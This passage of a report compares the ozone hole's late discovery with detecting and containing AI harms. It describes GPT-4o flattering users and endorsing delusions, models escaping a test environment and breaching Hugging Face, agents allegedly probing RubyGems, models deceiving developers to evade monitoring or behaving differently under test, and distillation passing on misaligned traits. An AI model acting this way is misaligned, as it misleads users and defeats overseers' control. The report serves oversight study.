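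The negotiators could not have relied on proof that CFCs caused the hole, because the aircraft flights that produced the best evidence had begun on 23 August and were still going on when governments signed. Bhartia and McPeters point out that plans to phase out the gases predated the discovery, and say the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the hole gave policymakers no clear signal at the time, because scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs were responsible. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, the policy scholar Edward Parson stresses the international scientific assessment of the mid-1980s, which gave the negotiators an agreed account of the risk.

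Jonathan Shanklin thinks the discovery undoubtedly helped the negotiators reach agreement. He says it also helped that manufacturers could make substitutes, that the public connected thinner ozone with cancer, and that nobody was asking people to change how they lived.

These accounts can be reconciled. Negotiators could leave the hole out of their formal reasoning and still feel pressure from ministers and voters who had read about it in the newspapers. The *New York Times* had printed NASA's map almost two years before the signing. Nobody can measure that pressure, and the witnesses may be biased, since a diplomat may prefer to believe that governments acted on foresight and a discoverer that the discovery mattered. I don't think the dates can settle the question, so the later amendments are a better place to look for the hole's influence.

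The structure of the industry made agreement easier. A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and in the 1970s developing countries accounted for less than 5 percent of CFC use. After a 1972 workshop, 19 companies formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research at universities and government laboratories. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed controls for years but came to accept international limits in 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The big producers could also expect to sell many of the replacements.

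Substitutes helped make the treaty possible, but many reached the market only because of it. Chemists had developed and tested the refrigerant HFC-134a in the 1970s, but according to Willi and colleagues, nobody produced it commercially until after the Protocol. In January 1988, after a year of research, AT&T and Bell Laboratories announced a cleaning fluid made from plant compounds that could replace half of all CFC-113 within a year. That May, American food packers agreed to stop using CFC-12 within a year.

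### From a cut to a ban

The limits agreed in 1987 would not have closed the hole. Emissions of CFC-12 had to fall by 82 percent just to stop its concentration in the atmosphere from rising, and the treaty required a cut of only 50 percent. But the treaty required governments to review the limits regularly in light of new science. In London in 1990, they turned the cut into a ban on CFCs from 2000 and extended the controls to carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the CFC ban forward to 1996 and extended the controls to methyl bromide and the HCFCs, which are substitutes for CFCs that deplete ozone less.

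The box equation for CFC-12 gives a rough estimate of how much chlorine each version would have allowed. The table assumes that emissions stayed at their 1985 rate until mid-1993, that every country then followed the schedule for industrial countries, and that emissions fell as soon as production did. In the first row, emissions instead grow by 3 percent a year from 1985.

| Rules | CFC-12 in 2050 (parts per trillion) | Chlorine in that CFC-12 (parts per trillion) |
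| --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | about 3,500 | about 7,000 |
| Montreal, 1987 | about 770 | about 1,530 |
| London, 1990 | about 330 | about 660 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | about 310 | about 620 |

The air held 380 parts per trillion of CFC-12 in 1985. Under the first treaty, that amount would have doubled by 2050 and still been rising. The London treaty accounted for most of the improvement for this gas, while the Copenhagen treaty mattered more for the other gases it covered. The calculation underestimates CFC-12 under all three treaties, because developing countries had until 2010 to phase it out and old equipment kept leaking. It gives about 400 parts per trillion for 2024 under the Copenhagen schedule, but the actual figure was 484.

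The decisive tightening of the Protocol came after the Antarctic flights had shown that chlorine was responsible. By then scientists had also reported ozone losses over the northern middle latitudes, so the hole was not the only new evidence. Still, this order of events fits the other half of Bhartia and McPeters's judgement, that the discovery did much to persuade the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out. The Protocol's success was not assured, and Richard Stolarski told NASA Earth Observatory that it had worked better than he expected.

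### A world without controls

*The ozone layer* (Prather, Midgley and Rowland, 1996) was an early study of what would have happened if governments had not acted. Willi and colleagues count it among the studies that found that continued growth in emissions would have caused severe ozone depletion worldwide by the middle of this century.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated that world in more detail. They used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affected one another, and assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065.

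In the simulation, EESC reached 29,600 parts per trillion in 2050, about ten times its level in a comparison case with the treaty. The Arctic had a spring ozone hole by 2020, and the Antarctic hole lasted all year by about 2030. Shortly before 2040, the global average ozone column fell below 220 DU, the threshold that now defines the hole.

In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics persisted until the early 2050s, then almost vanished within six years. The air there was rising faster, which cooled it enough to start the same self-reinforcing ozone loss as over Antarctica.

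By 2065, the UV index, a measure of the strength of sunburning light, would have passed 30 at noon in midsummer in the northern middle latitudes. Fair skin would have burned in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

The results depend heavily on the growth rate. At 3 percent a year, production increases almost fifteenfold between 1974 and 2065. American production had been growing by almost 9 percent a year before 1974, so 3 percent is not extravagant, but nobody can know whether growth at that rate would have lasted. Ozone in the model fell roughly in proportion to EESC, so slower growth would mainly have postponed the losses. In the box equation, CFC-12 reaches 3,500 parts per trillion in 2050 if emissions grow by 3 percent a year from 1985, in about 2084 if they grow by 1.5 percent, and never if they stay constant.

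In the simulation, people also make more of these gases every year while ozone holes open over both poles. Governments would surely have acted eventually, so it is better to treat the figures for 2065 as a measure of the danger than as a forecast. The model also left out some physical effects that would have limited the damage, such as the shorter CFC lifetimes that faster circulation would have caused.

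Later studies have identified other kinds of damage. Lab Online's *CFC ban gave Earth a chance against global warming* describes a simulation in which ultraviolet light over most of Europe, the United States and central Asia is stronger by 2050 than it is in the tropics today. Such light stunts plants, so they and the soil store less carbon. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025) credit the treaty with delaying climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly. Willi and colleagues cite a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that full implementation of the treaty would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million deaths from it in the United States alone.

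### Acting earlier or later

In their own study, Willi and colleagues examined what would have happened if the whole world had acted in 1975, using chemicals and methods that were already available or soon would be. In their scenario, the use of CFCs falls by 97 percent in sprays and by half in insulating foam, better servicing reduces leaks, and from 1980 HCFC-22 replaces a fifth of the CFC-12 in refrigeration. They then tracked each year's production until it escaped into the air. They left halons, methyl chloroform and the other gases as they were in the historical record.

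In the scenario where the world acted in 1975, the hole still formed, but EESC over Antarctica peaked about 30 percent lower, at roughly the actual 1985 level, and the hole disappeared about 25 years sooner. Over the middle latitudes, the peak was 20 percent lower and recovery came about 20 years sooner. Such action was politically unlikely, since only a few countries banned even CFC sprays. Willi and colleagues do not call the real response unreasonable. In the 1970s there was no credible estimate of the costs, and scientists expected noticeable ozone losses only in the middle of the 21st century.

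The box equation can also give a rough estimate of the effect of acting later. The dates below use the same assumptions as the table of treaty versions, so they are too early, but the differences between them are informative.

| Timing | CFC-12 returns to its 1985 amount |
| --- | --- |
| Copenhagen schedule | about 2029 |
| First treaty on time, complete ban ten years late | about 2054 |
| Every cut ten years late | about 2064 |

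Ten more years of delay would have set recovery back by 25 to 35 years. In 1993, emissions at the 1985 rate would have added about 16 parts per trillion a year more than the atmosphere removed. Once emissions stopped, the concentration would have fallen by only about 5 parts per trillion a year. Each extra year of emissions therefore takes about three years to undo, in addition to the year itself. The setback is smaller for gases with shorter lifetimes.

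The middle row is probably closest to the effect of a late discovery, because negotiations were already under way. But it would have taken more than one piece of bad luck to delay the discovery by ten years. In the version of his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (Crutzen, 1995), that appears in *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016), Crutzen calls the discovery "a close call". He argues that without the persistence of Farman's team, the hole might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and a treaty might have seemed far less urgent.

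Without the British paper on the Halley measurements, the discovery would more likely have been delayed by a year or two than by ten. NASA had noticed the low satellite readings independently and showed its map in August 1985. But people would have lacked a record going back to the 1950s and might have argued for longer about whether the low values were new.

### If the gases had contained bromine

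Unlike chlorine, bromine can destroy ozone on the scale seen over Antarctica without cold clouds. Crutzen puts it at almost a hundred times as dangerous as chlorine, atom for atom. He argues that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

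A rough calculation supports him, with a qualification. In 1985 the CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air carried about 1,360 parts per trillion of chlorine. In EESC, each bromine atom counts as 60 chlorine atoms, so the same amount of bromine would have counted as about 82,000 parts per trillion, nearly three times the 2050 level in the simulation without controls. But many bromine gases break up sooner than CFCs. Halon-1202, which is CFC-12 with bromine in place of its chlorine, lasts only two or three years. Emitted at the 1985 rate of CFC-12, it would have levelled off at about 50 parts per trillion. Its bromine would still have counted as about 6,000 parts per trillion of chlorine, eight times as much as the chlorine in the real CFC-12, but most of it would have gone within a decade of a ban. Halon-1301 lasts for about 70 years, so if manufacturers had chosen that gas, the ozone loss would have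 been severe and the recovery slow.

Crutzen concluded that people had been extremely lucky, and noted that nobody had worried about the effect of chlorine or bromine on the atmosphere before 1974. Manufacturers had, however, begun to wonder where their gases went. In its invitation to the 1972 workshop, DuPont acknowledged that the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of fluorocarbons a year, and proposed studying their effects on plants and animals. Molina and Rowland were the first to examine their effects on the stratosphere.

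Their warning owed more to research than to luck, but the chemistry of chlorine was pure luck. The location of the clouds was also lucky, in a way. The clouds made the ozone loss far worse than anyone had predicted, but they concentrated it over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. The loss there alarmed the rest of the world when ozone elsewhere had thinned by only a few percent.

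## Could a harm from AI be missed in the same ways?

Scientists discovered the ozone hole late for several reasons, including forecasts that predicted ozone loss in the wrong place and a backlog of unprocessed readings. Each reason has a rough counterpart in a documented AI case. The facts of the AI cases come from companies, lawyers and journalists, but the comparisons with ozone are this report's interpretation.

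### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

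OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

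A small shift in weights can be enough. In this example, with invented numbers, the total score is a weighted sum of the two signals:

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

With the first pair of weights, training favours the honest reply. With the second it favours the flattering one, although neither reply has changed.

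Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. No release test measured flattery, which harms well-meaning users. Ozone researchers had similarly concentrated on heights near 40 kilometres because their theory predicted the largest effect there.

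The parallel is imperfect because the ozone forecasters did not know about the reactions on ice clouds, whereas OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while. Some were also researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research had not yet reached the people deciding on releases. OpenAI was more like the British Antarctic Survey of the 1970s, which knew of the warning about CFCs but checked ozone in the wrong months, February and March.

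OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with reactions to the old version. This was weak evidence, because a model that has learned to please people will do well in a test of whether it pleases them. At Halley, by contrast, Shanklin could check the first instrument by running a second one beside it.

The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to its good measurements and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases on the strength of such impressions, even when the measurements look good.

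Farman had faced a similar choice, but although he had good reason to doubt the first low October, he could only wait for the next spring to check it. OpenAI's choice is harder to judge, because nobody outside the company knows how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless. If that happens at most releases, their unease was weak evidence of a problem. Even so, OpenAI could have held the update back for a few weeks to test for whatever was bothering them, and it would have lost little by waiting.

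After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

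### A benchmark that marked right answers wrong

In 1984 a false reading of about 300 DU from the South Pole led NASA to doubt a satellite that was working properly. AI developers have reference instruments too, called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. One of the most widely used was SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024.

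Each problem comes from a real fault in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before it was repaired, and has to write its own repair. Software then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

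To build the set, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and discarded the faulty ones. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, describes this review as rigorous in *SWE-bench Verified* and mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the problems still had errors. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wondered whether the models or the problems were at fault. It took 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of them, or 82, had serious faults in the tests or the description:

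| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests demand one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests look for a function by a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests cover more than the description | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three faults, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 138 were problems that o3 had trouble solving, so the share for the whole set is lower. But 82 problems are 16 percent of the 500, well above the earlier estimate. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best model of the time.

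The second fault pushed scores the other way. The problems and their repairs are public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or the description word for word for some problems. GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's newest models, had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, a test required an option that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release in which the real programmers had introduced it.

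Even a solution that passes the tests may not be good work. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review solutions to 95 of the problems. The maintainers found many of the solutions that had passed the tests not good enough to accept.

The score also depends on how the test is run. Models' scores rose significantly when Epoch AI improved the software they use to read and edit the code and raised the limits on how much text they could process. An ozone scientist would call this a calibration change. A benchmark score of 75 percent means little without the version of the software that produced it, just as a Dobson reading of 200 DU means little without the instrument's constant.

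The faults in SWE-bench Verified harmed nobody directly, but they matter because developers use such scores to judge how capable a model is, and OpenAI tracks progress in programming as part of its procedure for managing severe risks. Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is, exposure to the answers makes it look stronger, and nobody can work out the net effect from the score.

The ozone case was simpler because the South Pole error affected one station in one season, and an independent instrument overhead gave different readings. The benchmark's faults affected everyone who used it, so laboratories that got similar scores were not confirming each other's results. OpenAI looked for the faults only when progress slowed. It now recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs that models had seen the answers.

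### Who has to report an incident

Halley's readings never reached the Canadian archive, and the letter from Cambridge to Wallops apparently never reached the satellite team at Goddard. A law that requires people to send reports to one office can prevent this kind of failure if it covers the right events. The European Union and California both have such laws.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems people build with them. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways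 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The other set of rules covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. Providers of these systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one purpose of this duty, which the Commission expected to start in August 2026. An amendment then postponed the high-risk duties, which include incident reporting, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates and adds that the AI Office will receive the reports when one company makes both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

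California enacted its law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of these models.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
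| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose models | providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | without undue delay | enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | providers of the systems | national authorities or the AI Office | | duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | first public summary due from January 2027 |

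If an incident in California poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
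- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. On a plain reading, the flattering update would fall outside all four categories, as would most harms that affect many people slightly. Skin cancers from a thinner ozone layer would not meet the definition either, because no single incident causes them.

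The duty to report also excludes smaller models. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't have to report, whatever the model does, though the law encourages it to. The California Department of Technology is collecting comments on the definitions of frontier models and developers, and must by law recommend any changes by 1 January 2027.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider in some ways. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The link to the AI system can be indirect. But the firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, so providers largely have to decide what is serious enough.

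In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

OpenAI did not report the other two. In one, its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, used a German-language website as an improvised forum. In the other, independent security researchers say, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The researchers published their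 account in September, about four months after the events. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be taking a narrow view of the duty to report.

The AI Office learned of the RubyGems case without an official report, just as NASA could have learned of Halley's readings without the archive. Both depended on outsiders having evidence they could examine. The researchers could see what the agents had done to a public registry, but outsiders cannot examine events inside a company's own computers.

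Disclosure increased that month. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in models and will track such cases regularly.

Companies' reports to California are confidential, and the annual summary will contain only anonymised totals. This may make companies more willing to report, but it prevents outsiders from comparing cases. Shanklin could look up published figures from other stations while preparing the British ozone paper, but a researcher who suspects a pattern across several AI companies has no similar published figures to check.

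### Conversations that nobody reads

There are far more AI conversations than there were readings in the Halley backlog. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, and each conversation took a minute to read, reading them all would take about 8.3 million hours a week, or 208,000 people working full time.

Nobody needs to read them all to find a common problem. If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n contains no example is

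(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in one conversation in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5 percent chance of containing no example of it. A few people could read that many in a week, but they would also have to recognise the fault. If the fault occurs in one conversation in a million, the sample would have to be about 3 million for the same chance, yet the fault would still affect 500 conversations every week.

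To find rare faults, companies have to use software, and language models can do much of the reading. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5 questioned each of the three models about the benchmark's problems, with up to 15 exchanges per problem and freedom to change its approach. Covering all 500 problems would take up to 22,500 exchanges. After each exchange, another model rated how much the reply revealed, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer to the model, and people then reviewed the cases that OpenAI published.

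This kind of reading can remove a backlog, but not the expectations the Survey also had to overcome. The judge in the audit had a specific thing to look for. NASA's software flagged very low ozone readings, but not the gradual fall that came before them. A model that searches conversations for bomb-making or fraud could likewise pass over a thousand flattering replies.

Finding unexpected faults requires a different search, such as sorting conversations by topic or tone and comparing this month's with those from the same month a year earlier. That is closer to what Shanklin did when he compared ozone readings from recent Octobers with those from the 1960s.

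### How long each fault lasted before anyone noticed

| Case | Start | Recognition | Detection lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctic ozone loss | 1975 to 1979 | May 1985 | about 6 to 10 years |
| Unreported CFC-11 | around the start of 2013 | May 2018 | a little over 5 years |
| Faults in SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | about 18 months |
| RubyGems incident | May 2026 | September 2026 | about 4 months |
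| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |

The lags are not strictly comparable, because recognition means that OpenAI knew in the case of GPT-4o and means publication in the others. People had known for some time that SWE-bench Verified contained errors, though not how many. The table also includes only faults that somebody found, so it cannot show an AI harm that began in 2023 and is still unnoticed, which would have the longest lag of the AI cases.

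Still, the three days set this case apart from ozone. Nobody can see or feel the ozone column, and almost nobody lives under the hole. Hundreds of millions of people were using the flattering model, and many of them had used the previous version the day before. Users usually notice a sudden change quickly when they can see it directly.

A gradual increase in flattery might have been missed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the same total increase had been spread evenly over five updates, users comparing each version with the last would have had only a fifth of the change to notice each time.

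Users are also poor detectors of harms that show up only in totals. A&O Shearman, a law firm, mentions discriminatory loan approvals as an example of an AI incident in finance that affects fundamental rights. Suppose a system approves 50 percent of applicants from one group and 47 percent of equally qualified applicants from another. Each applicant sees a single decision. To be about 95 percent confident that a gap of d is not chance, when the approval rate is near p, someone has to compare roughly

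n ≈ 8 × p × (1 − p) / d²

applicants from each group. For a gap of three percentage points this is about 2,200. The lender has those records, but somebody has to decide to make the comparison, as somebody eventually did with the October readings.

Even people who are looking for a harm need something to measure. Ozone is a single physical quantity, so stations in Japan and Britain can both report it in Dobson units, and if two instruments disagree, scientists can run them side by side to find out why. There is no such unit for flattery by an AI model. One laboratory might count how often a model praises a bad business plan, and another how often it drops a correct answer when the user objects. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, and no formula converts one score into the other.

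Safety in general also lacks a common unit of measurement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that AI companies partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices that would let regulators see them while leaving companies free to make them. The classification would not supply a common unit, but it would show when two companies were measuring different things.

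An AI model can also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, whereas measuring the ozone over Halley did not change it.

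## What remains of an AI system after its harm is noticed?

Once scientists knew that CFCs were destroying ozone, they also knew what had to be eliminated and roughly how long the atmosphere would take to remove it. It is less obvious what has to be eliminated when an AI system is harmful. The company that made the model can switch it off, but other people may hold copies or may have trained new models from it, and businesses may have come to depend on it. The hosted model, the copies, the new models and the dependence can each last anywhere from a day to many years after the harm is discovered.

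### A model that only its maker runs

A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, so the provider can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to replace a flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. Retiring GPT-4o altogether has taken much longer.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), a programmer who quotes the release notes on a weblog, was surprised that the older models were removed at the same time, and found many users very unhappy about losing GPT-4o. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that users complained the new model was colder. On 8 August, in an update Willison also quotes, OpenAI promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. The chief executive announced its return on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores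 GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By the end of January 2026, 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage is of all ChatGPT users, and there were at least as many as the 500 million a week in April 2025, then at least half a million people were still choosing it.

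| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
| --- | --- |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to restore the version from before the flattering update |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| 12 August 2025 | OpenAI announces its return |
| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT again |
| 3 April 2026 | Business customers lose it in their custom assistants |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of two 2024 versions for outside developers |

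The last two dates come from OpenAI's help page and its list of retirements. In some cases a developer may be able to keep using a retired model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computers.

None of this delay had a technical cause. OpenAI had withdrawn a different version for flattery, so the slow retirement of the versions that stayed is poor evidence that a dangerous hosted model would remain available. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, but reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons. The events of August 2025 are more worrying because they showed that users can push a company to bring a model back, and users are most likely to defend a model that pleases them too much.

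### Copies that anyone can download

Anyone can download, copy and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot turn those copies off. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from written descriptions, is a well-documented case. The company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

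On 20 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He had searched LAION-5B, an index of more than 5 billion images and captions from the web, for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Using digital fingerprints of known illegal images and other methods, he found many hundreds of known images of abuse. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION's index. In Fortune (2023), Thiel called on legitimate sites to stop offering older versions of the model for download, particularly versions without safeguards, which people often used to make abusive images.

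LAION took its index down at once and published a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. The cleanup could not change a model already trained on the old index. Runway left Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, until 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company about the model days earlier. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was maintaining.

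After Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, other users uploaded it again. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) put the model's downloads on the site at more than 3 million a month, several months after the removal. In March 2026, the main re-uploaded copy had 1.51 million downloads listed on Hugging Face's *Image Generation* page, where counts normally cover the past month. A separate archive copy had another 163,000. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which is two years newer, had 86,500.

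More copies were online that summer. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* is a copy of a copy, and it links to a file that is "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so matching hashes mean that the two files are the same. Another user's upload, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, carries a notice that it mirrors the page Runway took down.

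These figures suggest that demand halved in about a year, though the two counts may not cover the same page. They also measure use only roughly. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, and that many of these requests come from automated software. A person who downloaded the model in 2022 and has used it daily since adds nothing to this month's count.

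When one site tightens its rules, models can move to another. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, counted 23,947 image models made for purposes that the big hosting sites prohibit or restrict, about three-quarters of them sexual. The day after the popular host Civitai introduced stricter rules on 23 April 2025, many of these models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. By May 2026 the archive listed 8,318 of them, and Civitai had banned 997 of those. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites a similar case, in which about 5,000 models that imitate real people moved to Hugging Face after Civitai banned such models.

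But many of the archive's files are on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could remove a large part of the collection by acting against a few hundred users, although it could not delete copies on private computers.

### Models made from other models

People usually fine-tune an existing large model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, rather than train one from nothing. LoRA, the common method that needs the least computing power, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on file. Hawkins and colleagues report that 20 pictures of a person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes are enough to make a model that produces fake images of that person. They found almost 35,000 such models, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Of the 2,000 they examined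 closely, 96 percent targeted women.

Stable Diffusion has many descendants of this kind. Among the 22,135 models in Wang and colleagues' collection whose makers named the original, 4,812 (22 percent) came from Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, more than three years after those versions came out. Deleting every copy of the original would disable most of these descendants, because a LoRA file does nothing without the model it modifies, but the copies have spread too widely for anyone to delete them all.

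A model can also learn from another's output, a process called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", without mentioning the animal. When they trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, it sometimes acquired the same obsession. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that one student answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

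A liking for cats is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues got a similar result with a teacher they had trained to behave badly, even after removing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Inspecting the data would therefore not have protected the student. However, the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, and the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, it is less of a concern for developers who train all of a model's parameters. Students would still inherit traits in the ordinary way, since a student trained on flattering answers learns to flatter whatever the method.

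When a provider such as OpenAI switches off a hosted model, any models that other developers have distilled from it, by training them on its output, can also remain in use. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), American investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of leading American models and copy their abilities.

### Businesses and data centres

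The committee's report, written jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is mainly about dependence. It appeared on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

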